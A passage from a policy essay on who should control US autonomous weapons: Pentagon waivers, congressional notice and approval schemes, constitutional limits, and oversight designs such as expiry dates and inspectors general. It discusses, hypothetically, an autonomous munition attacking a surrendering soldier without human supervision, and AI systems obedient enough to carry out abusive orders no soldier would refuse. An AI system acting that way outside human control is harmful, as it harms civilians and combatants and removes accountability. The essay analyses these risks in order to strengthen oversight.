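A rule that exists only inside a department is weaker still. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that Hegseth's January strategy had "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgment. That was probably wrong, because in June the White House ordered an update to the directive containing the requirement, and a defence official was still citing the directive that month. But the strategy, a memorandum on buying software faster, left informed readers unsure whether the rule still existed.

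Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association defended the waivers in the Senate bills as very strict, because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation for each one. A waiver can restrain officials if it is hard enough to obtain, and Slotkin's error-rate test would make it so. But Klare conceded that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress".

The usual argument for waivers is that war produces situations no legislator foresaw. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who wants much stronger congressional control, accepts this. He writes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) that building and using government AI involves too many choices for Congress to settle in advance. He concludes that Congress should judge each important system when the executive is ready to use it.

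Some decisions must therefore wait until an unforeseen case arises, but the executive need not make them alone. A better argument for executive discretion is that the executive can act faster than Congress. This argument is strong in the week an enemy starts jamming drones, but much weaker if the waiver is still in force a year later, when Congress has had time to vote.

### Soldiers and officials who might refuse

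O'Keefe worries mainly about AI replacing soldiers and civil servants, who must obey the law, can go to prison for breaking it, and lack many of the legal protections a president has. Some of them will refuse an abusive order or report it. The threat of prosecution or disgrace would not deter an AI system built to be "unwaveringly obedient," and a single system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

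The My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, partly supports the argument. Hugh Thompson, an army helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing civilians, then reported the killing. His superiors covered it up. A year later Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about the massacre from men who were there, wrote to members of Congress and the Pentagon, and the army opened a serious investigation. But the killers could also have refused, so using human soldiers makes refusal possible but does not make it likely.

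O'Keefe is mostly concerned with power at home. He suggests requiring approval for uses such as prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the United States. The argument is weaker for a weapon used abroad, because planners, lawyers and a launch crew still take part. But if the Army's hypothetical loitering munition attacks a surrendering soldier after losing its link, no American sees the attack, nobody is in a position to refuse, and there may be no witness to write to Congress. A recording could partly replace the witness if the munition's data survived and somebody outside the unit were required to examine it.

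The people who remain may also be less free to object. Lederman told the panel that intelligence officials under Trump must give the president the intelligence he wants or lose their jobs. Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota added that a president could use AI to monitor whether government workers follow presidential priorities. These problems would weaken internal checks even if the Pentagon fielded no more autonomous weapons.

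### Who answers for the use of force

Defenders of executive discretion reply that voters already have a check because they elect the president. Hegseth and Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche used this argument against Anthropic, and it was reasonable against an unelected private company. It is weaker against Congress, whose members are also elected.

The argument also depends on voters knowing what they are judging. They can judge a president on a public war such as the one with Iran, but they can't react to a waiver described only in a letter that a committee keeps private. The Deputy Secretary who grants the waiver is an appointee, and a second-term president cannot run again.

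Responsibility can be hard to trace even when an incident becomes public. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability". After a drone strike, outsiders may not know whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. With AI, developers, data suppliers and contractors might also have caused an error, and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to contractors.

According to the Lieber Institute, the American position is that humans retain responsibility whatever the machine does. Just Security agrees that this is the law, but points out that flawed data, a bad recommendation and a careless operator may all contribute to the same strike. A government can therefore hold the commander responsible and still be unable to work out what went wrong.

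One remedy is to accept responsibility in advance, as Deeks mentions Volvo does for accidents caused by its self-driving cars. A signed waiver could do something similar for a weapon, which is probably the strongest argument for having waivers. An official who signs one admits that a rule applies and takes responsibility for setting it aside, whereas an official who decides that a weapon already allows "appropriate" judgment may never have to defend that opinion.

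*Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) builds on this idea by proposing that the president sign an "AI Determination" before the government uses a high-risk AI tool, such as one that can start using physical force by itself. The determination would describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it. The president would have to conclude that the tool was necessary and lawful and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Certain committees would be notified soon afterwards and would later receive reports of significant failures or changes. If this took too much of the president's time, cabinet members could sign instead.

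Patel doubts that this model suits all military AI. Notice works best for separate, identifiable acts, while software that supports battlefield command may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. This is a serious problem for targeting software like Maven but a smaller one for waivers, since each waiver is a single decision about a particular weapon.

A signed approval helps oversight only if the document survives and somebody reads it. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a finding that retroactively approved CIA help with an arms shipment to Iran. His national security adviser later destroyed the finding. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring written findings and forbidding retroactive ones. It has not similarly banned retroactive waivers under Directive 3000.09.

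### Speed, lives and supervision

Officers and defence companies often argue that strict rules will lead to more deaths. Eric Wesley, a retired lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, argue this in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). They fear that more civilians and Americans could die under a rigid requirement for real-time approval. The typical operator they describe has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire, and has seconds to confirm a decision the software has already made. They write that the operator's click "may reassure the public" but may also become a ritual.

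They compare human and machine performance in two areas. A young soldier who recognised 80 per cent of the vehicles on a set of flash cards could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks. A study of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's robot taxis found fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had.

The tank comparison is limited evidence, because recognising a tank is only part of deciding whether to attack it. The taxi comparison is better evidence that a machine can be safer than a person. But researchers could reach that conclusion because they had the taxis' crash records and a benchmark for human drivers, whereas the public has no such records for autonomous weapons.

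Still, the claim that a supervised weapon isn't always safer is sound. Automation bias can make a supervisor's approval nearly worthless, and in 2003 Patriot batteries killed three allied aircrew even though people were operating them. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, similarly criticizes the phrase "human in the loop" because it sets no threshold for the quality of the human's involvement. He thinks it encourages policymakers to add a person to the process and do nothing more. He proposes meaningful human control at several stages, which he argues the Pentagon already applies in a disjointed form.

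Wesley and Poynton's standard is stricter than their argument first suggests. They would require commanders to set the target class, the area and the time limit, and to "retain the ability to supervise and terminate operations". The Army's munition would not meet that standard once its link was cut.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a compromise in which Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon used lethal force. The rule would exclude urgent defence, and operational commanders could waive it. A minimum time is easy to check, but five seconds is less time than the West Point cadets had to identify one aircraft in a clear picture. The proposal would also let officers far below the Deputy Secretary grant waivers.

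Defenders of discretion also fear losing ground to China and Russia. Coons and Reed share this concern, and their summary begins with the need for speed before describing oversight as "not a brake on adoption". Rivals may well refuse limits that the United States accepts. China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a declaration at a recent summit on military AI in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Horowitz warned afterwards that negotiations on binding rules could lose touch with what armies are doing.

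Rules become outdated, and the Pentagon took ten years to revise its first directive on autonomous weapons. But Congress passes a defence act every year and can correct a bad provision in the next one. Concerns about speed apply mainly to bans and to approvals required during combat. Notifying a congressional committee of a waiver would not delay anyone in combat, and China would gain little if the notice stayed confidential.

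### Who controls the armed forces under the Constitution

A president might also argue that Congress has no power to require human control. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, make rules about captures, and raise armies and a navy. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may not fund armies for more than two years at a time. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, nearly all of title 10 is based on a clause that lets Congress make rules for governing the armed forces. Article II makes the president commander in chief but does not define the job.

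Few people dispute that the rules clause covers military justice, pay and organisation. Rudesill (2018) argues in *The Land and Naval Forces Clause* that the clause also gives Congress power over operations. If so, a law on who may approve an attack is an ordinary use of the clause.

The executive branch usually claims that the president alone controls military tactics. Deeks and Waxman (2023), in *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, examine that claim through a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. They think such claims are often overstated, though the limits of the president's power are unclear because Congress has seldom tested them. They found only one law restricting a president's use of an existing weapon. It covered anti-personnel mines, and Congress repealed it before it had any effect. But starting in 1946, Congress also kept nuclear weapons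 in the custody of a civilian commission until the president ordered their transfer.

A less familiar objection to a human control law concerns the chain of command. In 1996 the Justice Department advised that only the president can choose who performs particular command functions. Deeks and Waxman suggest that government lawyers could extend this reasoning from people to machines and argue that a president can delegate a decision to software. Supporters of the law could reply that it protects the president's command by stopping a machine from making decisions the president never made.

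When Trump signed the FY2026 defence act, the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) objected to limits on the personnel and equipment he considers "necessary or advisable for the successful conduct of military missions", a phrase also used in the 1996 advice. A law banning unsupervised weapons would almost certainly attract the same objection.

Lawyers usually approach such conflicts through *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which became more influential than the main one, sorted presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress has said.

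| Congress's position | The president's power | If the Army fields the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has authorised the act | At its greatest | It uses a waiver that a statute provides, as in Slotkin's bill |
| Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | It uses the waiver in today's directive |
| Congress has forbidden it | At its "lowest ebb" | It ignores a statutory ban |

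The directive's waiver may be closer to the first category than the table shows. Congress has known about the waiver for years and has required only notice, which government lawyers could describe as acceptance.

In the third category, a president can win only if the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress may not limit. Older cases mostly favour Congress. In 1799 a navy captain followed orders to seize ships sailing from French ports, although Congress had authorised the seizure only of ships sailing to them. The Supreme Court held in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) that he owed the owners damages. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) the court rejected President Bush's military commissions partly because they departed from rules Congress had made. But in 2015 the court let a president disregard a statute on how passports describe Jerusalem, because only the president can recognise foreign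 governments.

Congress would probably have the better argument for a general rule about which weapons the armed forces may field. Its position would be weaker if the rule told a commander how to fight a particular battle, and weakest if the country were under sudden attack. Deeks and Waxman argue that a ban on funds to develop a weapon is legally safer than a ban on using it, because deciding what weapons the armed forces own is clearly Congress's job. Deeks has also told congressional staff that the power of the purse is Congress's strongest source of authority over military AI, and that a "human in the loop" rule would face objections based on the president's powers as commander in chief (Brookings, *Regulating the use of artificial intelligence (AI) on the battlefield*).

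Because the constitutional position is uncertain, even sceptics have a reason to accept a narrow waiver. A president who can act lawfully in an emergency has less need to claim a power to ignore the law altogether.

### Whether a court would decide

Courts are unlikely to settle any of this soon, because judges often treat decisions about military force as political questions that belong to the other branches. After American missiles destroyed a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998, its owners sued, and in 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to decide whether the attack had been justified. The family of someone killed by an autonomous weapon abroad would face the same obstacle.

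Soldiers have a more direct stake, but their challenges in court haven't been much more successful. Michael New, an army medic, refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia for a mission in Macedonia and argued that the deployment was illegal. The military courts convicted him and left the legality of the deployment to Congress and the president. In 2016 Captain Nathan Smith sued over the war against the Islamic State. The appeals court dismissed his case as moot because he had left active duty.

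A contractor could more easily get a court to hear the dispute. Two courts heard Anthropic's challenge because the company had lost business, and a manufacturer could sue in the same way if a new law blocked its weapon. Its lawyers might then argue that the law intruded on the president's powers. Even so, a president who disliked a human control rule would more likely sign it and add a statement reserving the right to disregard it, as Deeks and Waxman predict for the nuclear bill, and that could leave the dispute unresolved for decades.

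This makes provisions that work without a judge more valuable. Officials who spend money Congress has withheld can face criminal penalties, so a funding ban gives accountants and programme managers a personal reason to comply.

### Designs between a ban and free discretion

Deeks argued in a 2026 lecture that people agree more easily on procedures than on substance, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary. Legislators who can't agree on how much human judgment a weapon needs may still agree that waivers should expire, or that someone should count them.

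| Design | Objection it answers | Objection it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit on each waiver, with renewal | An urgent need can become permanent by neglect | The same officials can renew it |
| Automatic expiry, with no renewal | Officials can excuse themselves indefinitely | Troops may lose a weapon they depend on |
| Notice before use | Congress learns too late to object | Notice is not consent |
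| Review by an inspector general | Members cannot check secret or technical claims | The president can remove the inspector |
| Published counts | Voters know nothing about waivers | A number says little about the weapon |
| Sunset clause on the waiver power | Congress must win a vote to take the power back | Members may renew it without much scrutiny |

American emergency law shows how little a renewable time limit can achieve. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have continued it every year for more than four decades. A waiver with a one-year limit could likewise be renewed year after year unless each renewal required new evidence.

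Automatic expiry is stricter because the weapon must then go through the ordinary review. Slotkin's bill comes close by limiting waivers to two years. The Pentagon could evade an expiry date by changing the weapon slightly and issuing a new waiver, so a statute would need to treat close variants as the same weapon. Congress would also face great pressure to extend a waiver that was due to expire during a battle.

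Prior notice would cause less delay than its opponents suggest. The Deputy Secretary already has to put the reasons for a waiver in writing, and could send them to the committees on the day of signing. Members could then respond during any remaining training or testing. An administration could still claim that a waiver was too urgent for prior notice, so a good rule would set a fallback, such as notice within 48 hours of first use.

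Inspectors general investigate government departments from within and report to both Congress and the department's head. The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified tests and interview the engineers, which few members of Congress could do usefully. Unlike the other designs in the table, review by an inspector general could also cover decisions that never produce a waiver, such as an official's finding that a weapon is exempt or that its level of human judgment is appropriate.

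The weakness of internal oversight is its limited independence from the executive. The Secretary of Defense can stop some of the inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, though Congress must receive the reasons. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. That September, a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Patel proposes that Congress require minimum staffing for internal oversight offices and let their officials report directly to congressional committees.

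Publishing counts takes little effort, and the Pentagon gave a count of senior reviews in 2019. Secrecy doesn't rule out publishing a total, since intelligence agencies publish how many foreigners they target under one large surveillance programme (nearly 300,000 in 2024). The duty to publish should be in a statute, because a president can cancel an executive order. In 2016 Obama ordered yearly figures on deaths from strikes outside areas of active hostilities, and Trump cancelled that requirement in 2019.

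The effect of a sunset clause depends on what it ends. The duty to send Congress yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons ends in 2029, which will reduce oversight. Coons and Reed would require reports through 2037. A sunset on the waiver power would increase oversight, because the executive would have to persuade Congress to renew it. Congress has put sunset clauses on the surveillance programme. It renewed the programme in 2012, 2018 and 2024, but the deadlines made the agencies defend it in public, and the 2024 extension was for only two years.

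O'Keefe's plan gives Congress more power than any of these. It would ban AI from certain sensitive uses by default, and the president would have to submit a detailed proposal for each system. Congress could then allow the system by ordinary law, with whatever conditions it chose. Officials and suppliers who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, which would answer González's question about enforcement. The plan would also satisfy Chappell's demand for a vote.

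The success of O'Keefe's plan would depend on a Congress that is often deadlocked and short of technical staff. He admits this and proposes a new congressional office of AI experts, with separate staff for each party. He would also have some classes of system approved in advance, possibly including "narrow" AI built for a single task. The Army munition's target-recognition program might fit that description. If Congress extended the plan to weapons and kept that exception, the Army could field the munition without a vote.
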